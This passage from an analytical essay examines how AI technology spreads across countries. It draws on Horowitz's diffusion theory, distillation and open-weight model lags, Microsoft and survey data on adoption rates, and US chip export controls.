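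Even without delays, small effects would be hard to detect. American productivity growth commonly varies by about a percentage point from one year to the next. If that variation is random, the number of years it takes to detect a lasting change is roughly

(2 × typical yearly variation ÷ size of the change)²

A boost of 0.3 points would take about 44 years to stand out, a boost of 1 point would take about 4 years, and a boost of 3 points would be obvious almost at once. The figures for late 2026 therefore show that explosive growth has not begun in the United States, but they cannot distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one ten times as large.

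## Why technology sold to the public tends to cross borders

Even very fast growth could stay in one country, so the argument also needs step 3, that what companies sell crosses borders. The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes the best-known case for this in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

### Electricity or stealth aircraft

Horowitz thinks AI has more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine than with a weapon. Electricity runs machines in every industry, so companies in many countries have reasons to improve it, and no single government controls all of those companies. Remarks like Vladimir Putin's in 2017, that whoever led in AI would rule the world, instead treat AI as a weapon like a missile, which has only one use.

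*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Horowitz wrote with Gregory Allen, Elsa Kania and Paul Scharre for CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes the same comparison. Electricity gave armies radio and radar, which changed how they fought, but also electric detonators, which only replaced burning fuses. Horowitz and his co-authors expected AI to have a similar mix of military uses, many of them close to civilian ones. Software that tags holiday photographs works much like software that picks out objects in drone footage.

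Commercial demand speeds up the spread of a technology because sellers look for customers abroad and their profits encourage firms in other countries to make something similar. Nineteenth-century armies valued railways for moving troops, but demand for fast freight helped build dense networks around the world, so no country kept a lasting lead.

Horowitz uses stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect, as a contrasting case. They had no civilian buyers, so few people outside the military worked on the technology. They were also complex, expensive and secret. The United States kept its lead for about a generation.

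This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Horowitz also calls stealth an outlier, harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. If rivals eventually copy most military technology too, commercial sale mainly affects how long copying takes.

### Money and organisational change

A country may have access to a technology without being able to use it well. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, first developed for major military innovations, who adopts an innovation and how quickly depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether armed forces can build on commercial products. Organisational change makes an innovation harder to adopt if it alters what a force sees as its main task or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

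The aircraft carrier shows why the second requirement matters. Britain invented it in 1918 and could afford to build more. But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw carriers as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields and overtook the British.

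The theory implies that rich, powerful states pull further ahead when an innovation is expensive but fits the way they already work. When an innovation requires a new way of working, the leading state may fall behind. The table applies the theory to five innovations, with rough ratings of their cost and how much change they require.

| Innovation | Cost to armed forces | Organisational change | Result, or what the theory implies |
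|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Moderate, since commercial traffic supported the networks | Large | Spread quickly; Prussia was first to exploit them fully in war |
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | Very large | The inventor fell behind; the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed |
| Stealth aircraft | Very high, with no civilian market | Small | One country led for a generation |
| AI that recognises images | Low once someone has trained it | Small | Fast spread and little change in relative power |
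| Swarms of cheap drones | Low per drone | Large | Wide access, but leading air forces may be slow to adapt |

Access to the same technology doesn't guarantee equal gains. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Similarly, factory owners who bought electric motors but kept their old layouts didn't get the full benefit.

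### Sales, publications and staff

Selling technology to foreign customers is the most direct way it crosses borders. A report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes how Chinese network equipment spread in the United States. Another House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Telephone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread the same way. Police departments, farmers and power grid operators were using them widely before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

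AI models are easier to sell abroad than drones because customers can rent them over the internet. OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers choose among models from many companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter are Chinese, though their popularity there overstates their share of the whole market because most users of Anthropic's Claude get it elsewhere.

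Published research spreads methods as well as products. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building AI, to the public in 2015, and CNAS described a culture in which researchers published widely and put trained models online for free. Leading companies have since become more secretive, but others still publish. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released the weights of its Olmo 3 model along with the data and code used to build it. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much data. Anyone, including the largest companies, can now build on its methods, data and code.

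Sometimes a rival can reproduce a technology after learning only that it is possible. Horowitz calls this "vicarious knowledge" in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020). Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within seven weeks of the first. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing it within seven months. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, had several imitators within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is speculative.

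The followers avoided dead ends, but they still had to work out the details and train a model. That may take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

Staff also carry knowledge between companies, as when researchers left OpenAI for Mistral AI in France. In 2020 Horowitz expected skilled people to become less scarce as universities around the world trained more of them. But the movement of staff can also favour the leading country. Britain once tried to stop its artisans from leaving by law, and American AI companies now use high pay to keep their researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

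### Training on a rival's answers

When a company sells access to a model, a rival can send the model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. People usually call this distillation.

DeepSeek demonstrated how well this works by using R1's answers to train smaller models from another Chinese company, Alibaba. Epoch AI gives the scores on three tests:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | General maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
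|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier maths test but only about half on the science test. So a distilled model can look much stronger on some tests than it would be in general use.

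Distilling R1, which means training another model on its answers, takes about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. The House chairs write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identities.

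Followers have far less compute than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold gap, perhaps by reducing the compute a follower needs severalfold. The follower's model still has to learn by trial and error to reason well in unfamiliar settings. The leader can also stop selling access to its best models, which would prevent followers from distilling them.

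### Open-weight models and how far they trail

Once someone has published an open-weight model, it can spread without a seller. Past technologies took an average of 45 years to reach a given country, but people almost anywhere with an internet connection can download such a model on the day of its release. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers.

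Epoch AI used its index of general ability to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading models from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

For the four-month figure, an open model counts as having caught up if random error in the scores could plausibly explain its deficit. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November.

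Most other estimates are longer. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI lists its own more recent results in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
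|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

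The private tests probably measure usefulness better, since developers can tune a model to public ones. All of these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Six to ten months is therefore a more realistic estimate than four.

It may seem odd that companies with a tenth of the compute are only months behind. But when the frontier moves quickly, a large gap in compute amounts to a short delay:

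lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor combines larger training runs with more efficient methods. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 12. A tenfold gap then means a lag of about 11 months. If distillation and copying reduce the effective gap to threefold, the lag falls to about 5 months. That is close to Epoch AI's general estimate, but the match could be luck because all the inputs are rough.

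The formula also shows why measuring the lag in months can mislead. If frontier progress sped up, the lag would shrink even if the follower remained just as far behind in compute. On Epoch AI's index, open models are 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes as a rival to the leading American models on key tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable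 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### American companies on Chinese models

The two House chairs investigated Chinese open-weight models because they were spreading into the United States, the country that leads in AI. The chairs found American businesses of all sizes adopting them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the three companies the chairs studied: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

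Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from the report. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built one of its main products on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an outside programmer identified the model. Over a year, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models.

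The chairs were arguing for restrictions, such as a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. But much of the evidence of use came from the companies themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate it.

Chinese technology had reached Airbnb and DoorDash, but neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so in this case wide use brought the makers almost no direct income. The chairs expect this to change. They report that leading Chinese developers are running at a heavy loss with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

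Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It could not take back weights already downloaded, but it could stop the supply of new ones. DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system might take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses almost at once.

### Falling prices

Foreign customers also have to be able to afford the technology, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling. The latest measured drop comes from AISI's hacking tasks, on which DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 98 percent less.

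The cost fell much less in AISI's other comparison. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, matched a Claude model four months older at $6.12 per task, 60 percent less than the Claude model's $15.17. The larger drop, from Opus 4.5 to V4-Pro, applies only to short tasks, because V4-Pro was clearly worse at longer, multi-step attacks.

Better methods can explain only part of the larger fall. If they make models three times as efficient each year, costs should drop by about 37 percent in five months. The rest could come from a smaller model, a thinner profit margin or a subsidy. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which can rise again if investors or governments stop covering losses.

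Even so, buyers content with last year's performance have cheap options. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones.

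### Three exceptions

Horowitz acknowledged that AI could spread slowly in some cases, such as when it comes from secret military research. For example, software that directs a whole battle at machine speed has few civilian counterparts, and it must keep working while an enemy tries to hack and deceive it. He expected such software to be less common than adapted commercial software but to give its developers a longer lead.

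The second exception is compute that most countries can't afford. Training a model takes far more compute than running the finished model once, so CNAS expected trained models to spread more easily than the ability to train them. In 2020 Horowitz thought the falling cost of computing power would lower this barrier. Computing did get cheaper, but the leading companies responded by building far larger systems, and some of their data centres will soon cost tens of billions of dollars each.

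Horowitz suggested in 2018 that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead in AI or follow closely, but the highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison came from the United States and China. His prediction that AI would be widely available has held up better than his prediction that many countries would compete to make it.

Compute can also limit who runs a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just storing them takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is about what 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each can hold. A university could rent that many chips, but serving a whole country would take far more. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China is well placed to use its open models because it can deploy them in its own factories and robots, an advantage few importing countries share.

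The third exception is general AI, which can do many kinds of work instead of one. Horowitz set it aside in 2018 but doubted that any country would secure a lead before others caught up. By 2020 Horowitz thought a general system "would give a first mover a substantial advantage".

### Whether the argument still holds for general models

Both of Horowitz's articles are about narrow AI, such as a program that plays the board game Go. In 2020 Horowitz described a general system as one that could write other algorithms, work in many fields and learn new things without forgetting old ones. Today's leading models do the first two, but the last is doubtful because there is little evidence that they learn much from experience after training. By that standard, AI now largely falls under the third exception.

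So far, AI's generality has not stopped it from spreading. The best open-weight models are general too, and in one respect generality helps them spread. A bank has no use for a program that only plays Go, but it can use a single Qwen model to answer customers, summarise calls and write programs.

Generality also weakens the exception for secret military research, because a commercial model can turn out to have military uses. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. The model's jump in hacking ability was one of the largest AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would match it. The House chairs report that by September an American developer had found Zhipu AI's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found the previous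 version of Zhipu's model significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

It is harder to judge how much a lead of several months matters. Horowitz argued that a lead would have unclear effects on power if a rival followed closely. That is reasonable for image recognition, where a six-month-old system does nearly the same job as a new one. But a general model can also help to build its successor. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

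General models could also weaken the incentive to sell. The maker of a narrow program for reading X-rays earns money by selling it to hospitals, because it has no hospitals of its own. A company with a model that could do most kinds of mental work could use it to compete with its customers, or keep the best version for research and sell an older one. Step 3 depends on companies still earning more by selling their best models than by keeping them.

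## How widely AI is used across countries

A product can be on sale in a country where few people use it, so step 3 alone doesn't show how far AI has spread. The widest regular count comes from Microsoft. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text, makes pictures or produces code on request. The latest edition, released in September 2026, covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

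### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft compares the Global North (rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea) with the Global South (most of Africa and Latin America, and parts of Asia). The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from a report on Microsoft's figures by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

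Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, percent:

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

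The North had about 10 more AI users per 100 working-age people than the South in early 2025, and about 13 more by mid-2026. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between their rates of use hardly changed. The gap in percentage points widened because the North started from a higher rate.

Microsoft emphasises the gap and correctly describes it as widening, but a gap in percentage points usually widens early in the spread of any technology, even when the follower is on the same path as the leader. It narrows only when the leader begins to run out of new users. Use in the South rose by 3.1 points in a little over a year, and at that pace the South would reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028, a delay of about three and a half years.

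Microsoft's world average implies that about 79 percent of working-age people, and therefore roughly two in three AI users, live in the Global South.

### The United States in 21st place

The early-2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), except those for Japan and Thailand, which are derived from growth rates Microsoft published later. The latest figures for the United States, South Korea and Japan come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

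| Country | First half of 2025, percent | Second quarter of 2026, percent | Increase in share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 73.3 | 23% |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 64.3 | 10% |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 49.9 | 20% |
| France | 40.9 | 49.6 | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4 | 43.7 | 20% |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 40.6 | 57% |
| United States | 26.3 | 33.0 | 25% |
| Japan | about 16.8 | 24.7 | 47% |
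| Thailand | about 9.1 | 13.4 | 47% |

American companies make many of the leading models, yet the United States ranked 21st in AI use. Most of the countries ahead of it have no leading model of their own, so people don't need a domestic AI industry to use AI.

The ranking is less useful for judging the size of the American market. Singapore is a single city, with no rural population to pull down its average. The third of working-age Americans who use AI still number around 70 million, about ten times the number of users in the United Arab Emirates.

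### Estimates built on Windows data

Microsoft bases its estimate of AI use on device records, not a survey, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Windows desktops and tablets send Microsoft anonymous records of whether their users visited any of 19 AI tools, so a single visit counts the same as daily use. Microsoft scales these records up to the whole population, adjusting for how common such devices are, how much people go online by phone and how many users share data.

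The method works best where most people have a Windows computer. Suppose 20 percent of a country's internet users have one and the rest have only a phone. If 40 percent of the computer owners use AI but only 20 percent of the phone-only users do, then 24 percent of all internet users use AI (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20). An analyst who assumed that phone-only users behave like computer owners would report 40 percent. Microsoft's corrections are more careful, but they still depend on a guess about people whose devices it can't observe.

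Microsoft's figures could also understate AI use, because someone in Kenya who asks Meta's assistant a question in WhatsApp on a phone leaves no record on a Windows machine. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses a regional average, which hides the differences between countries that the ranking is meant to show.

China is the largest problem for Microsoft's estimates of AI use, because Microsoft has limited coverage of parts of the country and its list of tools includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen but omits Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, put the number of generative AI users at 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Microsoft's average for the Global South at that time was 13.1 percent.

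China has a little under a quarter of the South's working-age people. If Microsoft's figure for China were 20 points too low, the South's average would be about 21 percent instead of 16, and the ratio between North and South would fall from 1.8 to 1.4. The Chinese survey may overstate use, since it probably counts people who encounter AI inside another app. Even so, the exact ratio is unreliable while one country's figure can change it this much.

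### What surveys find

Surveys also suggest that Microsoft's figures are too low for some rich countries. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, while Microsoft's figure for the second half of that year was 28 percent. Online panels may attract people who like technology, but that is unlikely to have doubled the result.

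In a survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 said they had used generative AI in 2025. The share was 48.4 percent in Denmark and 19.9 percent in Italy, whereas Microsoft's figures for the two countries are almost equal, at 28.7 and 27.8 percent. The broad pattern of more use in richer regions is therefore fairly reliable, but a country's exact place in the ranking isn't, and the United States might well be higher than 21st.

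### What AI companies and web traffic show

Other sources record how much people use AI, as well as how many do. Anthropic's Economic Index draws on use of its own model, Claude. The edition of September 2025 compared countries with a simple measure:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age people

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per person as Indians did, a far larger difference than any in Microsoft's regional averages. The United States came sixth, well above its place in Microsoft's ranking. Many Claude users are programmers, and Claude is unavailable in China, so these scores are a poor measure of AI use in general but a better one of intensive professional use.

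OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, also from September 2025, gives a more hopeful picture. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. The number was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though such growth rates are easier to reach from a very low base. About seven in ten messages were unrelated to paid work.

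OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (January 2026) compares how deeply countries use ChatGPT. Among more than 70 countries where ChatGPT is most popular, some use its "thinking capabilities", which work through complex problems in several steps, three times as much per person as others. OpenAI found that income alone did not explain the differences. But the sample probably leaves out many of the poorest countries, because it covers only those where ChatGPT is most popular. The page also comes from an OpenAI programme that works with governments and has an interest in making them worry about falling behind.

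Web traffic estimates offer a check that doesn't rely on data from AI companies. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses such estimates from the firm Similarweb. World Bank economists used web traffic to estimate that in 2025 ChatGPT reached 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries, about 5 or 6 percent in middle-income ones and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. The middle-income figure misses the Chinese tools that people in China use instead of ChatGPT, but it is harder to attribute the low-income figure to missing data.

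The "Global South" is too broad a category for judging how widely AI is used. It includes South Africa, where IT-Online puts use at 23.1 percent in early 2026, slightly higher than in Japan at the time, as well as countries where hardly anyone has used a chatbot.

### Trying AI, relying on it and rebuilding work around it

Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe in April as one user, the same as an engineer who works with AI agents all day. The share of people counted as users falls quickly under stricter definitions. In Eurostat's survey, 32.7 percent of people had used generative AI, but only 15.1 percent had used it for work. In the United States, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers spent 5.7 percent of their working hours using it, when more than half of adults were users.

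Surveys of businesses vary even more. *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which 65 percent of Irish companies used AI, up from 45 percent a year earlier, compared with 64 percent in the United Kingdom and 54 percent across Europe. Eurostat's official survey for 2025 found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, ranging from 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. The AWS figures are more recent, but EU use rose by only 6.5 points in the year to 2025, so a year's growth can't explain most of the difference. AWS sells AI services, and its survey probably counts lighter use.

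Comparing AI use by firms in two countries is risky unless the same office asked both the same question, because wording can matter as much as who asks. In autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau found that about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about AI use in any business function, the figure rose to about 17 percent, and it grew further in 2026.

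| What counts as use | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any visit to one of 19 tools (Microsoft) | United States, second half of 2025 | 28% of people aged 15–64 |
| Any use (survey by Bick and colleagues) | United States, August 2025 | 55% of people aged 18–64 |
| Any use (Eurostat) | European Union, 2025 | 33% of people aged 16–74 |
| Use for work (Eurostat) | European Union, 2025 | 15% of people aged 16–74 |
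| Time spent using AI (Bick and colleagues) | United States, August 2025 | 6% of working hours |
| Any use by a firm (AWS survey) | Europe, 2026 | 54% of firms |
| Any use by a firm (Eurostat) | European Union, 2025 | 20% of firms with ten or more employees |

There is much less evidence on rebuilding work around AI, and most of it is opinion. Singapore ranks second in the world in AI use. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66 percent of AI users there said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, but only 24 percent thought their leaders clearly agreed on a strategy for AI, slightly below the world average of 26 percent. Kitson likewise found that Irish companies were struggling to turn AI use into transformation.

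Software is the main exception. Programmers uploaded code to GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing it, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78 percent more than a year before. Proposed code changes linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These numbers measure activity, and a lot of the new code may be worth little, but programmers are handing over enough work to have changed how they do their jobs.

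### Income, electricity and internet access

Income predicts use well. 邱 (2026), in *AI也有貧富差距？* ("Does AI have a wealth gap too?"), reports that a Google study published in July found AI use per person closely tracking GDP per person. Anthropic put a number on the relationship in 2025. Across countries, 1 percent more GDP per head went with about 0.7 percent more use of Claude per head, or

ratio of use = (ratio of incomes)^0.7

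By this rule, a country ten times as rich as another uses Claude about five times as much per person. There are large exceptions. Microsoft estimated AI use at 27.0 percent in Jordan and 27.3 percent in Finland in late 2025, although Finnish incomes are roughly ten times as high.

Income matters partly because it pays for everything a person needs before opening a chatbot. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack those basics. The report for early 2026 compares them by region:

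| Share of people with | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Generative AI (use) | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

People in the Global North are 1.37 times as likely to be online as people in the Global South. Among people who are online, those in the North are about 1.3 times as likely to use AI, and multiplying the two gives the full ratio of 1.79. Internet access therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. This split is rough, and Microsoft uses internet access as an input when it estimates AI use, so some of the connection between the two comes from the method.

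AI use would still differ between countries even if everyone had internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak management, institutions and data among the obstacles, along with electricity, connectivity and skills. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific AI to local languages and needs, and leave frontier models to others.

Policy may help too. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and Microsoft credits such early planning for the country's lead. About 67 percent of people there trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. But the country is also rich, well connected and full of foreign professionals, so it is hard to tell how much the planning contributed.

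### Korean, Japanese and the effect of language

South Korea and Japan are useful cases because nearly everyone in both countries already has electricity and internet access, while AI has become better at handling their languages. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. OpenAI made GPT-4o's improved Korean available to all users in April 2025 and released GPT-5 that August. In the second half of that year, AI use rose more in South Korea than in any other country.

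GPT-3.5 scored about 50 percent in Japanese on a broad test of knowledge, 20 points lower than in English. GPT-4o scored 80 percent in Japanese, 9 points lower than in English. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English.

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of people using AI rose by 57 percent in South Korea and 47 percent in Japan, but by only about 20 percent in Ireland, the United Kingdom and France, whose languages AI already handled well. This difference is consistent with language having held back use in South Korea and Japan.

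Other things happened at the same time, though. In April 2025, Koreans shared huge numbers of ChatGPT pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, which brought in millions of first-time users. The Korean government also set up a national AI committee that autumn and expanded AI education. Japan still trails South Korea by 16 points, even though the latest models are very good at both languages. The models' better language skills probably removed one obstacle, but adoption also depended on whether people saw a reason to use AI.

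Korean and Japanese also have an enormous amount of text for models to learn from, but many African languages have very little, so models may improve more slowly in those languages.

Price and availability also affect adoption. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. The Chinese company Huawei has helped promote it in Africa. DeepSeek has large shares of the market in countries where American services face restrictions, including 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It has few users in South Korea, where people have good alternatives.

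### Comparing the speed of spread

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history and reports that more than 1.2 billion people used it in under three years. The claim depends on the measure used, because that total includes everyone who has ever tried AI, while historical figures for the internet usually count current users.

A fairer test uses the share of the world's population and counts from when the public could first use each technology freely. Microsoft's figure of 18.8 percent of working-age people using AI equals about 12 percent of the world's population, if no one older or younger uses it. Generative AI reached that level three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet took about ten years, from 1993, when the World Wide Web became free for anyone to use, to 2003. So AI has spread nearly three times as fast as the internet,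 and far faster than older technologies, which took an average of 45 years just to arrive in a given country.

But early internet users had to buy a computer and pay for a connection, while most AI users only had to open a website. Facebook is a closer comparison because it also spread to people who were already online. It opened to the public in September 2006 and had 500 million users by July 2010, about a quarter of everyone online. After a similar time, generative AI had roughly a billion users, or about a sixth of the people now online. Even if Microsoft has missed several hundred million people in China, AI has spread among internet users at about the speed of a popular social network. Its record in absolute numbers depended heavily on the phones, computers and networks that people already had, and people without them can't adopt it as quickly.

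## What a state can keep from others

AI reached a billion people quickly because companies chose to sell it or give it away, and governments let them. The main objection to step 3 of the argument is that companies and governments can reverse those decisions.

A government can stop exports of AI chips or of the machines that make them. It can also control who uses the data centres where the chips run, or restrict access to the finished models. Models are the easiest of these to cut off, but also the easiest for others to replace.

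### Who makes AI chips

No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and the fast memory beside each processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC buys its equipment from a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms. The hardest item to replace is a machine that prints circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and costs more than $150 million.

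Britain failed to keep its textile machines at home partly because a good mechanic could copy a smuggled one. Nobody can copy one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines that way, and a stolen one would soon stop working without the company's engineers and spare parts. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China.

The United States therefore can't control the supply of chips without help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it depends on Taiwan for most of its own advanced chips. It has some legal leverage, because it claims authority over many foreign products that contain or rely on American technology. But allies that cooperate lose sales too. ASML earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China, from older types of machine that it could still ship there.

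### US export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the fastest AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and went on selling. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of these altered chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them.

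The department closed this gap in October 2023. It also extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

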